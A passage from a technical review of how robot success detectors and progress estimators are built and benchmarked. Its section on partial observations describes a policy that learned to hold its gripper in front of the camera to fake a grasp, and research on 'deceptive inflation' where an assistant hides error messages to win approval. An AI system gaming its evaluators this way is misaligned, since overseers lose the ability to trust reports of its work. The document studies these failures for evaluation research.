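The score at time $t$ uses only what has happened by then, so a robot could use it while working. To draw progress curves, however, Chen and colleagues rescale each run so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This requires the whole run and can make a failed attempt look successful. If the probability rises from 0.1% to 1% in a failed attempt and from 1% to 90% in a successful one, both rescaled curves end at 1. Only the raw scores distinguish the two attempts, and Chen and colleagues use those to detect success.

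They also use increases in the score to decide which moments of a demonstration a policy should imitate most. Each step gets the weight $e^{\beta(r_t-r_{t-1})}$, up to a cap, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights differ. Because $r$ is the logarithm of a probability, this weight equals the ratio of the current probability to the previous one, raised to the power $\beta$. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore gets the same weight as a rise from 40% to 80%.

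Naming the task can bias a model's judgement of what a robot did. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, told it that the robot was *unfolding* the shirt, and asked for a reward at each moment. The model wrote a program that measured how much the picture changed between frames, so any movement earned a reward. *D&A* also reports that GVL and TOPReward are biased towards judging attempts successful.

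Their remedy is to split the job between two calls to the model. The first gets the video and a list of the objects in the scene, but not the instruction, and describes the video. The second gets the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that. Because the second call doesn't get the video, it can't recover a detail that the description left out, such as a plug that is only partly inserted.

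### Comparing two moments

Instead of scoring one moment in isolation, a judge can compare two. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model that looks at a "before" and an "after" state, each from several cameras, along with pictures of the start and the goal. It returns a signed number between −1 and 1, called a hop. If $\Phi$ is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, the hop from state $p$ to state $q$ is

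$$H(p,q)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{1-\Phi(p)} & \text{for a step forward,}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\Phi(q)-\Phi(p)}{\Phi(p)} & \text{for a step back.}\end{cases}$$

A step forward is measured as a share of the distance remaining, and a step back as a share of the distance already covered. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance. Falling from 0.6 to 0.3 is a hop of −0.5. If the model predicted plain differences, small errors could add up to a total progress of 1.2. With hops, the total stays between 0 and 1, since no step can cover more than the remaining distance.

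Errors can still accumulate within that range, so Tan and colleagues average three estimates of progress. The first adds up the hops from moment to moment, the second compares the current state directly with the start, and the third compares it directly with the goal. The last two tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and an optional safeguard then reduces how much the progress estimate changes.

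People mark the frames that separate the sub-tasks of each demonstration, and each sub-task gets an equal share of the training scale. In a task with four parts, a two-second insertion counts for a quarter, the same as a 20-second approach. The examples of steps back come from the same successful demonstrations, with a later frame used as "before" and an earlier one as "after".

### Comparing two attempts

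It is hard to say whether a botched attempt was 35% or 50% complete, but people can often say which of two attempts was better. Preference learning turns such choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each attempt a score $R$ and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

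A network computes $R$ from the video. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices more probable. If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers $A$ is 73%. If the rater chose $B$, training lowers $A$'s score and raises $B$'s, with a larger adjustment when the predicted chance of that choice was lower.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of −7 and −8 also give 73%. Preferences alone therefore can't show whether an attempt succeeded, because one that wins every comparison may still have failed.

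One way round this is to train a single network to produce several kinds of output. *Robometer* (2026) does this with a vision-language model that estimates progress at each frame, the probability of success, and which of two attempts is better. Wan and colleagues report that its training data contains more than a million trajectories. Separate outputs allow a charger to be recorded as 90% of the way in and the task as failed. But the outputs share most of the network, so if it misidentifies the object the robot is holding, all three may be wrong.

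### Making failures out of successes

A judge needs examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations because people recorded them to train policies. So developers derive labels for partial or failed attempts from the successes. Liang and colleagues observe that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failed ending its negative examples cover.

The simplest label is elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of length $T$, the frame at time $t$ gets a progress value of $t/T$. These labels can be computed automatically, but they assume that every second brings the task closer to completion. If the demonstrator hesitates for four seconds in a ten-second video, the label rises by 0.4 while nothing happens. The labels also never fall, and every video ends at 1. A judge trained only on them gets no examples of dropped objects, wrong destinations or attempts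 that stall for good.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward function from a small set of demonstrations, some of which are partly rewound. A program plays a demonstration forwards to some point and then backwards, so the gripper appears to carry the cup towards the shelf and then away again, and the progress labels rise and then fall. The network marks only the first frame's position in the sequence, which makes it harder to infer progress from elapsed time. Rewinding trains the reward function to detect lost progress, provided that the loss looks like success in reverse. Many real setbacks look different. A dropped cup falls to the floor instead of retracing its path, and spilled water doesn't flow back into the glass.

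*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) combines two other methods. Its models watch a complete episode and grade the final state from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), where 4 means that one minor requirement is missing. Lee and colleagues chose five grades partly because, in simulation, policies learned faster when a trained model scored their progress than when one gave only a yes or no, and partly because people find five grades easier to apply consistently than a continuous scale.

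To turn successful videos into examples that deserve low grades, the researchers first cut some of them short. A drawer-opening video cut off a third of the way through shows an unfinished task. This teaches the judge not to accept an attempt that ends too early. But every clipped video is the beginning of a competent attempt, so none of them shows a bad grasp, a collision or a task finished badly.

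The other method keeps the video and changes the instruction. One model describes in detail what the robot did, and further language-model calls generate commands that the video fulfils only partly or not at all. If the robot puts a pepper into a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" gets none. The judge has to use the instruction to score such examples correctly, so it can learn to reject the wrong object or destination. These examples can't teach it to recognise clumsy movement, since the robot in the video did something correctly. The dataset won't include a charger whose pins miss the holes by two millimetres unless somebody recorded that failure.

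For both methods, another vision-language model checks each new example and discards it if its grade doesn't fit. The procedure is too slow to run while a robot is learning, so Lee and colleagues use it only to produce training data for a faster model.

They also tested how much the artificial failures helped. Their smaller model was off by 0.85 grades on average with the full training data, by 1.08 without the clipped videos, and by 1.45 without either kind of artificial failure. On the real policy attempts from RoboArena in the test, however, the artificial failures made almost no difference, with average errors of 0.81 with them and 0.80 without. This may be because the training data already included real RoboArena failures. The rest of the test contains clipped videos and swapped instructions made by the same procedure as the artificial training failures, although people checked the test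 examples. The overall improvement therefore shows that the judge learned to recognise these kinds of failure on many robots, but it is weaker evidence that the judge would recognise the failures those robots' policies really produce.

### Is the trade-off a law?

Wan and colleagues call the trade-off between availability and credibility an observation, based on their classification of published work. They did not measure the two properties on a common scale or run all four families on the same attempts. Availability also combines three things that don't always go together. For example, a supervisor with a hand on the controls can give an early verdict but only with a lot of effort, whereas checking a goal predicate takes almost no effort but may have to wait for the final state.

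Simulation is a counterexample, because a program can evaluate a goal predicate there exactly, at every step, with little computation. Wan and colleagues agree that rules give the strongest guarantees in their survey and are easy to check once the state is known, but on a real robot the state is hard to determine. The trade-off therefore seems to come from the difficulty of getting information about the world, and better sensors could make checks both easier and more exact.

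This pattern doesn't hold reliably among learned judges either. The eight-billion-parameter version of RoboReward graded episodes more accurately than GPT-5 and other much larger models. Its developers first had to collect and check tens of thousands of examples, but each verdict now takes little extra work. Whether that makes it more available depends on how many verdicts people need from it.

The pattern may be partly a matter of definition. Wan and colleagues say that credibility falls as a judgment becomes "gameable and self-serving", and a signal that comes from the policy itself is almost inherently self-serving. They also conclude, more modestly, that evidence of a signal's reliability gets harder to assemble as the judge gets closer to the policy, but a verifier that nobody has tested properly could still be accurate.

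Selection could produce the same pattern. People have little reason to publish or use a verifier that is both more expensive and less trustworthy than an existing one. Once such verifiers drop out, the rest will tend to show a trade-off even if cost and trustworthiness are otherwise unrelated.

A direct test would have people, rules, learned models and policy signals judge the same real robot attempts, and would record each verdict's errors and all the resources it required. Liang and colleagues come closest, with 27 evaluators on a shared set of robot videos, but their survey covers only evaluators that use large pretrained models.

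## How reliable learned success detectors and progress estimators are

Researchers measure how often a learned judge is wrong by running it on attempts that people have labelled. The error rate depends on which attempts they choose and which mistakes they count. For example, a judge can grade finished attempts well but fail to detect when the robot drops an object partway through.

### Grades for the final state

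Lee and colleagues released RoboRewardBench in January 2026, together with the RoboReward models described above. Each of its 2,831 test items pairs a robot video with an instruction and a grade from 1 to 5, on the scale those models use. The judge has to predict the grade. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between its grade $\hat r_i$ and the label $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|.$$

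These are the results for six of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested.

| Judge | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |

The best model is off by two thirds of a grade on average. That could mean it is one grade off on two attempts out of three, or that it grades five attempts out of six correctly and gives the sixth a 5 instead of a 1. The second would be much worse for anyone using it to detect success. If all five grades were equally common, a judge that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2 grades, so the weakest models may do worse than that.

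The benchmark's overall score weights 23 groups of data equally. The largest group, RoboArena, holds 1,000 attempts by real policies, which is over a third of the items but counts for only one twenty-third of the score. The other groups contain the clipped videos and swapped instructions described earlier, so the benchmark mostly measures how well judges recognise artificial failures.

Accuracy also varies widely between groups. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of household tasks and 1.366 on another set, in which a different robot reached for, grasped and placed objects. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot handling towels. A judge's average error over many robots is thus a poor guide to its error on a particular one.

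Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for reasoning about robots, ranked 11th. Lee and colleagues looked at some of its mistakes during robot training. In one video, the robot failed to grasp a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model gave the attempt a 5. When asked to describe the video, it correctly listed the objects on the table but then described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. In another video, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but only held it above the towel, and the model again gave a 5. It also gave a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers the usual sequence of events for such a task from partial evidence.

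Lee and colleagues compared RoboReward 8B with models from 2025 or earlier, and it no longer has the top score on RoboRewardBench. Memmel and colleagues report that D&A, their method of describing a video before assessing it, scores highest on the benchmark when it uses GPT-6 Astra.

### Labels for every moment

Liang and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to test whether a judge follows what happens during an attempt, which a final grade can't show. It contains 1,117 videos covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs learned policies on standard tasks with real robots, and none of the failures is staged.

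The labels record which of the task's conditions hold at each moment. Liang and colleagues produced them in three steps.

1. For each task, they listed the units that earn credit, such as a particular book standing on the shelf, and the rule for keeping that credit. A placement that has to last loses its credit if something undoes it. A required action keeps its credit after the robot moves on.
2. Annotators went through each attempt and marked when the robot completed a unit, failed at one, or undid one. Models proposed many of these events, and the annotators checked them against the video and added any that were missing.
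3. A program turned the units and events into a score over time.

In one attempt at putting books back, the robot completed two of the four units and then, at 19.6 seconds, swept the shelf and a shelved book off the table. The score dropped to zero, while a second label, which keeps credit for completed actions whatever happens later, ended at 0.25. The two labels ended differently in 73 attempts, which Liang and colleagues say is over a third of the total. The 1,117 videos must therefore come from fewer than 220 attempts, filmed by several cameras or reused with a narrower instruction.

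Natural recordings contain few cases where real success and its usual signs differ, so Liang and colleagues collected such cases in contrast suites. Each suite contains both attempts that deserve credit and similar-looking attempts that don't. One suite covers motion without effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper or pressing a switch that doesn't flip. Another covers broken constraints, such as putting the right product in the wrong basket. A third covers conditions that the robot achieves and later loses. A fourth changes only the camera view, and nearly every judge did worse with the poorer view.

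Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on these videos: 19 specialised reward models, 7 general-purpose vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers.

### Picking out the best attempts

The best judges did well at comparing whole attempts. For 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others, Liang and colleagues checked how often the attempt that a model gave the highest final score was the most complete one. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, was right in 85% of cases, and Jev 1.14 and the specialised model Flora-Rewarder were each right in 75%. A random choice would have been right 44% of the time.

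Filtering attempts by the judges' rankings also worked, but only with some judges. Overall, 47% of the attempts were fully complete, compared with all of those in the top tenth of Robometer's ranking and 93% of those in RoboReward's top tenth. Only 40% were complete in the top tenth ranked by VLAC-8B, another specialised model, which is below the 47% expected from random selection.

TOPReward picked the most complete attempt only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. This result may reflect the test more than the method, because Liang and colleagues used TOPReward's rescaled scores, which can make a failed attempt look successful.

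The contrast suites show how often a judge scores a failed attempt as highly as a success. Liang and colleagues took the 34 failures in which the robot moved but had no effect or broke a constraint, and counted how many reached the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. About half would do so if a judge's scores were unrelated to success. The share was 3% (one failure) for Flora-Rewarder, 6% (two) for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9% (three) for Robometer, compared with 50% for VLAC-Cut, 56% for TOPReward and 72% for VLAC-8B.

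### Noticing that progress was lost

Tracking an attempt as it unfolded was much harder. Liang and colleagues compared each judge's score with the task-state label at one-second intervals. The label changed in 17,381 intervals and fell in 1,702 of those (just under 10%).

They measured how well judges detected the falls with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of a judge's reported falls that are real, and recall, $R$, is the share of real falls that the judge reports:

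$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The best F1 from a single camera was 0.366, again by GPT-6.1 Sol, which received the whole video as a series of frames and gave each a completion percentage. When its percentage dropped, the label had also dropped in 74% of cases, but it detected only 24% of the drops in the label. When it instead received two neighbouring frames at a time and chose which was closer to the goal, it detected 36% of the drops, but two thirds of the drops it reported were false. Giving it views from three synchronised cameras raised its F1 on these paired frames to 0.514, on a smaller set of clips.

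A judge that answered "fell" in every interval would score 0.178, only slightly below TOPReward's 0.182. RoboReward scored 0.072 because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, so its output stayed the same in 73% of the intervals. Most specialised judges instead changed their ratings too often, and the median one lowered its rating in a quarter of the intervals in which the robot was making progress.

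The general-purpose models' response to a fall depended heavily on its cause. They responded fairly often to dropped objects and failed releases, which together caused 704 of the falls, but barely to the 54 falls that followed a placement in the wrong spot. Given whole videos, they caught at most 6% of these 54. A dropped object is visibly a setback, but a judge has to check the instruction to tell that an object is in the wrong basket. In one example, the robot released a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion.

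Judges made similar mistakes when the robot's motion had no effect. In one attempt to water a plant, the robot made the pouring movement but no water reached the plant. Liang and colleagues plotted nine judges' scores for this attempt, and six of the scores stayed level or rose.

Judges did better when the robot lost something it had already achieved. Robometer caught 55% of these falls and one version of Robo-Dopamine caught 68%, but RoboReward caught none. VLAC-Cut, which had the best F1 of the specialised judges using one camera, caught only 15%. In the attempt with the books, it gave a higher score after the shelf fell than before. All 66 of these falls came from seven attempts, so the percentages could easily change with more data.

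The figure of 0.366 partly reflects agreement with a labelling rule. The labelling program gives temporary credit while the robot tries a step and removes it if the try fails. About half of all the falls in the label, 863, mark the end of such a failed try. A judge that gives no credit until the step is complete has nothing to remove, but the test counts its unchanged score as a miss. The same rule can also cause falls after drops and wrong placements. In the wrong-basket example, the label returned to zero when the robot released the product, although the robot had not yet achieved anything it could lose. Only the 66 falls that followed the loss of an achieved condition are clearly free of this problem.

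### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Many published tests of progress estimators don't contain setbacks at all. They use value-order correlation, or VOC, which measures how closely a judge's scores $v_1,\dots,v_T$ follow the order of the frames:

$$\text{VOC}=\operatorname{corr}\bigl((v_1,\dots,v_T),(1,\dots,T)\bigr).$$

A VOC of 1 means the scores rise in step with time. Researchers usually compute VOC on successful demonstrations, in which the robot gets closer to the goal as time passes. A good judge will therefore have a high VOC, but so will any other method whose scores rise with time.

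Liang and colleagues included a clock to show this. It outputs the share of the attempt's duration that has passed, $v_t=t/T$, without using the video. Its VOC is 1.000, while the best real judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.929. The clock's output never falls, so its F1 for lost progress is zero. It also can't rank attempts, because it gives every attempt a final score of 1.

Real judges can score well for a similar reason. RoboReward had the fourth-highest VOC among the specialised models (0.807) but was the worst of them at noticing falls. In 52 of the 153 pairs of specialised models that Liang and colleagues compared, the model with the higher VOC had the lower F1 for falls. In attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished, 17 of the 27 judges usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

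A simple check would be to report the clock's result next to the judge's. There is also a trivial baseline for classifying each change as a rise or a fall. Nine out of ten changes are rises, so a program that always answers "rising" gets an average F1 of 0.474 over the two classes, which is higher than half of the specialised models that used one camera.

### Mistakes that the robot corrects

Better training data might help judges detect setbacks. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,156 episodes in which a robot handled parcels or scanned and stored medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each episode and the exact frames of errors such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The target score rises steadily within a stage, falls during a marked error and rises again towards the end of the stage.

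Wang and colleagues used these labels to train REMORA, a progress estimator with a memory of earlier frames. The memory matters because two stages of a task can look alike. If a frame could come from either 20% or 80% of the way through the task, an estimator that averages the two will output 50%, which is wrong in both cases. REMORA keeps both possibilities and picks the one closest to its previous estimate. Wang and colleagues report that it had smaller errors than SARM, an earlier estimator that also uses stage labels, and put moments in the right order more reliably.

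The comparison provides little evidence about errors in the parcel task, because the parcel data contain only 18 marked errors, lasting about 15 seconds in total. The bottle data are more informative, with 400 errors and about 12 minutes of marked video. In both tasks, every episode ends in success because the robot or its operator always recovers. The dataset can therefore test whether an estimator detects a mistake, but not how often a judge accepts an attempt that ends in failure.

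### Yes-or-no verdicts on familiar and unfamiliar robots

For many uses, a judge only has to decide whether the robot succeeded. FailBench tests judges on this decision, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. RoboJev is an open model that estimates the probability of success from ten frames of the main video and the last frame from any other camera. Chen (2026) trained it on 52,598 episodes and compared it with other models on three sets of attempts.

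Results on two of these sets are in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | SO-101 arm, 268 attempts | Unfamiliar labs and robots, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| The same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
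| Robometer | 67.7% | 59.8% |

RoboJev's training data included other recordings of the SO-101, a small robot arm, in the same surroundings. Training on robot data raised accuracy on that arm by seven percentage points but didn't help on unfamiliar robots. On the two of eight SO-101 tasks that were missing from the training data, RoboJev reached 92.5% accuracy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 96.3%, even though they received only four frames.

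RoboJev's probabilities were also less reliable on unfamiliar robots, where they differed from the observed success rates by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with 3 on the SO-101. Chen therefore recommends checking the judge on locally labelled attempts before choosing a threshold. He also acknowledges that he looked at the test sets while developing the released model, so its figures may be slightly optimistic.

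Robometer did poorly on this test but was among the best at ranking attempts on RRM-Bench-1K. The two tests use different videos. Also, scores that are uniformly too low leave a ranking unchanged, but they cause successes to be classified as failures when the test requires a yes-or-no judgment.

Rephrasing the task can also change the reward a judge gives. RoboRMBench tests for this with 2,390 attempts, and its title describes the rewards as contradictory. Chen calls this a known weakness of such judges and did not test RoboJev for it.

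Some learned judges don't reliably adjust their scores when the instruction changes. Liang and colleagues had models score moments when a robot had completed part of a task, once under an instruction for that part and once under an instruction for the whole task. The first score should be higher. It was higher in 68% to 90% of cases for the general-purpose models, but in only 29% to 38% for the Robo-Dopamine models.

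### When most attempts fail

A judge's accuracy doesn't show how far anyone can trust its acceptances. That also depends on how often the policy succeeds.

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures, and a policy succeeds 20% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, the detector labels 180 of the 200 successes and 80 of the 800 failures as successes, so 31% of the 260 attempts it labels as successes are actually failures.

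| True success rate | Success rate according to the detector | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 26% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 82% | 1% | 50% |

Every row uses the same detector. For a weak policy, most of the attempts it labels as successes may be failures, while for a strong policy, half of the attempts it rejects are successes. This matters because test sets often contain about as many successes as failures, whereas a policy that has just started to learn a task may fail nearly every time. Chen's three sets, for example, contain 434 attempts labelled as successes and 428 labelled as failures.

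Someone who only wants to know the policy's success rate can correct for these errors. If the detector accepts a share $a$ of successes and a share $b$ of failures, and accepts a share $q$ of all attempts, the true rate is

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}.$$

For the 20% policy, this gives $(0.26-0.10)/0.80=0.20$. The correction works only if $a$ and $b$ are right for the robot being evaluated. If the detector accepted 15% of this robot's failures instead of 10%, $q$ would be 30% and the corrected estimate would be 25%. The correction also can't identify which acceptances are false, so it doesn't help with training on the accepted attempts.

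RoboJev, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 78.2% on unfamiliar robots. If it accepted failures and rejected successes at the same rate, more than half of its acceptances would be wrong for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because Chen found that its probabilities on those robots tended to be too low, which suggests that it rejects successes at a higher rate than it accepts failures.

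### How often people are wrong

All these figures treat the human label as correct, but there is little evidence about how often it is. Du and colleagues found that people judging tasks in a simulated house were about 88% accurate. This is one of the few direct measurements, and it may not apply to real robots.

One person checked each item in RoboRewardBench, accepting or rejecting it after seeing the video, the proposed grade and an explanation by GPT-5 mini of why the grade was right. Seeing the explanation first may have made checkers more likely to agree with it. Lee and colleagues threw out every rejected item, which removes errors but probably also removes attempts that are hard to judge. With only one checker per item, nobody can calculate how often two people would have disagreed.

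Some disagreement would come from how the grades are defined. An attempt gets a 4 if it misses one minor requirement and a 3 if it misses a major one or several. The written rules count keeping a cloth under an object as minor, but no set of rules can cover every task.

In Chen's third set of attempts, one person labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets and marked 65 of them, nearly a third, as too unclear to judge. RoboJev was right on 93.3% of the other 135, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 94.1%. Chen did not measure whether a second person would have found the same clips clear.

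Errors in the labels also limit what a test can measure. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge will score 95%, and researchers can't distinguish it from a judge that makes real mistakes and gets the same score. Errors that people and models share raise the judge's score instead. If the video makes a hovering toy look like it is resting on the towel, the annotator and the judge may both accept the attempt, and the test will count the judge as correct.

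### Comparing judging with doing

In the SO-101 recordings, seven policies attempted eight tasks. In the test recordings, 111 of 268 attempts (41%) succeeded, and RoboJev judged the same attempts with a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. Success rate and balanced accuracy measure different things, so their ratio does not show how much easier judging is than doing.

A judge that guesses scores much higher than a policy that acts at random. A coin toss achieves 50% balanced accuracy, but an arm that moves at random will almost never put a ring on a peg. The gap is even wider with ordinary accuracy. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, a judge that rejects every attempt is right 95% of the time.

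The judge's score also depends on how the policies fail. A judge can score well on clumsy policies because an arm that never reaches the ring is easy to recognise as a failure. A better policy might fail by leaving the ring resting on the tip of the peg, which would be harder to spot.

RoboChallenge doesn't provide a cleaner comparison yet. In RRM-Bench-1K, 47% of attempts are complete, but that figure reflects sampling as well as the policies' ability, because Liang and colleagues deliberately drew their pool of candidates from attempts with no, partial and full success.

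Lee and colleagues trained a robot on different judges' verdicts and measured its success rate. This puts a judge's value in the same unit as a policy's, which makes the two easier to compare. On one task, the policy reached 50% success when trained on RoboReward's grades and 75% when trained on a person's, in 20 trials each.

Picking the most complete attempt gives another common scale for comparison. On the 28 RRM-Bench-1K tasks, random choice found that attempt 44% of the time, and a perfect judge would always find it. GPT-6.1 Sol found it 85% of the time, which is 73% of the possible improvement over random choice. Flora-Rewarder found it 75% of the time, or 55% of the possible improvement. Both judges chose among recordings of finished attempts, whereas a robot choosing its next motion needs the verdict before it moves.

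## Judging from cameras that do not show everything

A judge can also be wrong because the recording leaves out the part of the scene that decides the outcome. Wan and colleagues list this first among the reasons robot verifiers are hard to build. They note in their survey that people and programs often have to infer success from imperfect observations.

Suppose a robot has to put a cup upright on a table, and in some runs it drops the cup behind a box that blocks the only camera. The cup ends up upright in 80% of these runs and on its side in the rest, and nothing in the videos distinguishes the two outcomes. No judge that sees only the videos, however capable, can have an expected error rate below 20% on these runs, which is the rate it gets by accepting them all. Rejecting them all gives an error rate of 80%, and accepting four out of five at random gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

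In general, if $p(o)$ is the probability that a run with record $o$ succeeded, then

$$\text{error}(o)\;\ge\;\min\{\,p(o),\;1-p(o)\,\}.$$

The lowest possible error over all runs, or the floor, is the average of this quantity. If one run in ten ends behind the box and the camera shows the rest clearly, the floor is 2%. The record includes everything the judge receives, so earlier frames can help if, say, cups that tip over usually leave the gripper at an angle. Extra information can lower the floor but can't raise it. A better model with the same record can get closer to the floor but can't go below it.

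The figure of 80% depends on the policy as well as on what the camera shows. With a clumsier policy, only 30% of the hidden cups might stay upright, and the best verdict on an identical video would be "failure". The best verdict also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong acceptance does five times as much harm as a wrong rejection, rejecting the hidden runs does less harm overall, even when 80% of them succeeded.

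### The gripper in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known early case from joint work with DeepMind's safety team. A person used preference learning to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, by choosing between pairs of short clips of the robot. This took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time.

In a grasping task, the robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. From a single viewpoint, a gripper in front of an object can look much like a gripper around it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth.

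In the cup example, runs ended behind the box by accident. Here, training pushed the policy towards the ambiguous position because a convincing imitation of a grasp earned the same approval as a real one. The share of good-looking clips with good outcomes can therefore fall during training, even though the clips look the same as before.

### What feedback from partial observations rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, the policy has access to the full state of the world, while a person compares attempts using only observations. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of states $s$, and $O(s)$ what the person sees of it. The person forms a belief $B(s'\mid O(s))$ about which sequence $s'$ really happened and judges the attempt by its expected value:

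$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

The person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected values as the scores. Ordinary preference learning assumes the person saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and trains the policy to look good.

Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the person believes that 80% of cups dropped behind the box stay upright. A careful policy that works in plain view succeeds 70% of the time and scores 0.7 on average. A careless policy that always drops the cup behind the box succeeds only 30% of the time but scores 0.8, so training favours it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the person overestimates a policy's attempts more than a reference policy's and also gives them a higher average score. The definition doesn't require an intention to mislead.

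Excessive distrust causes a different problem. If the person believes that only 30% of hidden cups stay upright, they will rate a policy that succeeds 90% of the time behind the box below one that succeeds 70% of the time in plain view. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where a policy gives up real performance so that the person underestimates it less.

They proved that at least one of these problems must occur whenever training on what the person sees leads to the wrong policy, provided that the same state always produces the same observation. The proof rests on a simple identity. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent average value, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which the person over- and underestimates its attempts. Then

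$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^+-E^-.$$

The policy that looks best appears better than one that really is best, but it performs worse. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for the policy that looks best, so the right side must be larger too. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Even when we know what a person believes, their choices may not reveal what they want. Suppose two people each believe that a cup hidden behind a box has an 80% chance of being upright. One values an upright cup at 1 and a tipped one at 0, while the other values an upright cup at 0.75 and a tipped one at 1. Both would value the hidden cup at 0.8. If these outcomes only ever occur behind the box, both people make the same choices, and no number of comparisons can show which of them wants the cup upright.

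Lang and colleagues tested a correction for the evaluator's beliefs in two toy problems about installing software, where an assistant could hide error messages or produce overlong logs. Ordinary preference learning chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings tested. The corrected version found the best policy in three, but the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted that the feedback would leave the goal ambiguous. The algorithm was given the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, whereas a real evaluator's beliefs would be known far less precisely.

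An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaves would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing the outcomes. Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic, but an evaluator could at least estimate how often the hidden cups stay upright by looking behind the box after a random sample of runs. The evaluator would have to repeat the check as the policy changes.

### How much judges lose with a poor view

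Missing evidence is common in real recordings. Liang and colleagues labelled every video in RRM-Bench-1K by whether it shows enough to judge the task. They rated 715 views sufficient, 374 partial and 28 insufficient, so 36% of the views don't show enough for a full judgement. They took the correct answers from whichever cameras showed the decisive conditions, so a blocked camera didn't change the correct answer.

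To measure the effect, they paired 347 of the poorer views with a sufficient view of the same attempt. On the poorer views, 24 of the 26 judges had a lower average F1 for rises and falls in progress, and 15 of them dropped by at least 0.04. RynnValue-8B, a specialised model that estimates the time left until completion, dropped from 0.570 to 0.441. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 0.618 to 0.557. That was the second-best score on the poorer views, behind VLAC-Cut's 0.561.

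Even with a sufficient view, no judge scored above 0.618 out of 1. The largest loss from a poorer view was 0.129, so hidden evidence explains only part of the judges' errors. The judges also fail to use what the camera shows, and some of the apparent errors come from the rule, discussed earlier, for labelling failed tries.

None of the interfaces that Liang and colleagues tested lets a judge answer "cannot tell". On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still answered that progress was rising in 55% to 99% of the steps when they compared neighbouring frames. The prompt required them to choose a direction even when the evidence was ambiguous, and always answering "rising" would have been right 94% of the time (182 of 194 steps), so these answers don't necessarily show poor judgement. But anyone using the verdicts can't tell such a guess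 from an observation.

When the same models received whole videos and gave completion percentages, their scores for these blind views barely changed. This counted as an error in the test, because the task was progressing out of sight. A flat score can mean either that nothing happened or that the camera did not show what happened.

A low score can also be misleading when the camera misses part of the task. In one successful attempt, the robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. The front camera showed every step, but the wrist camera faced the front of the drawer and missed the placement. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. A training program that received the score from the wrist view would treat the attempt as a failure.

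### Adding cameras

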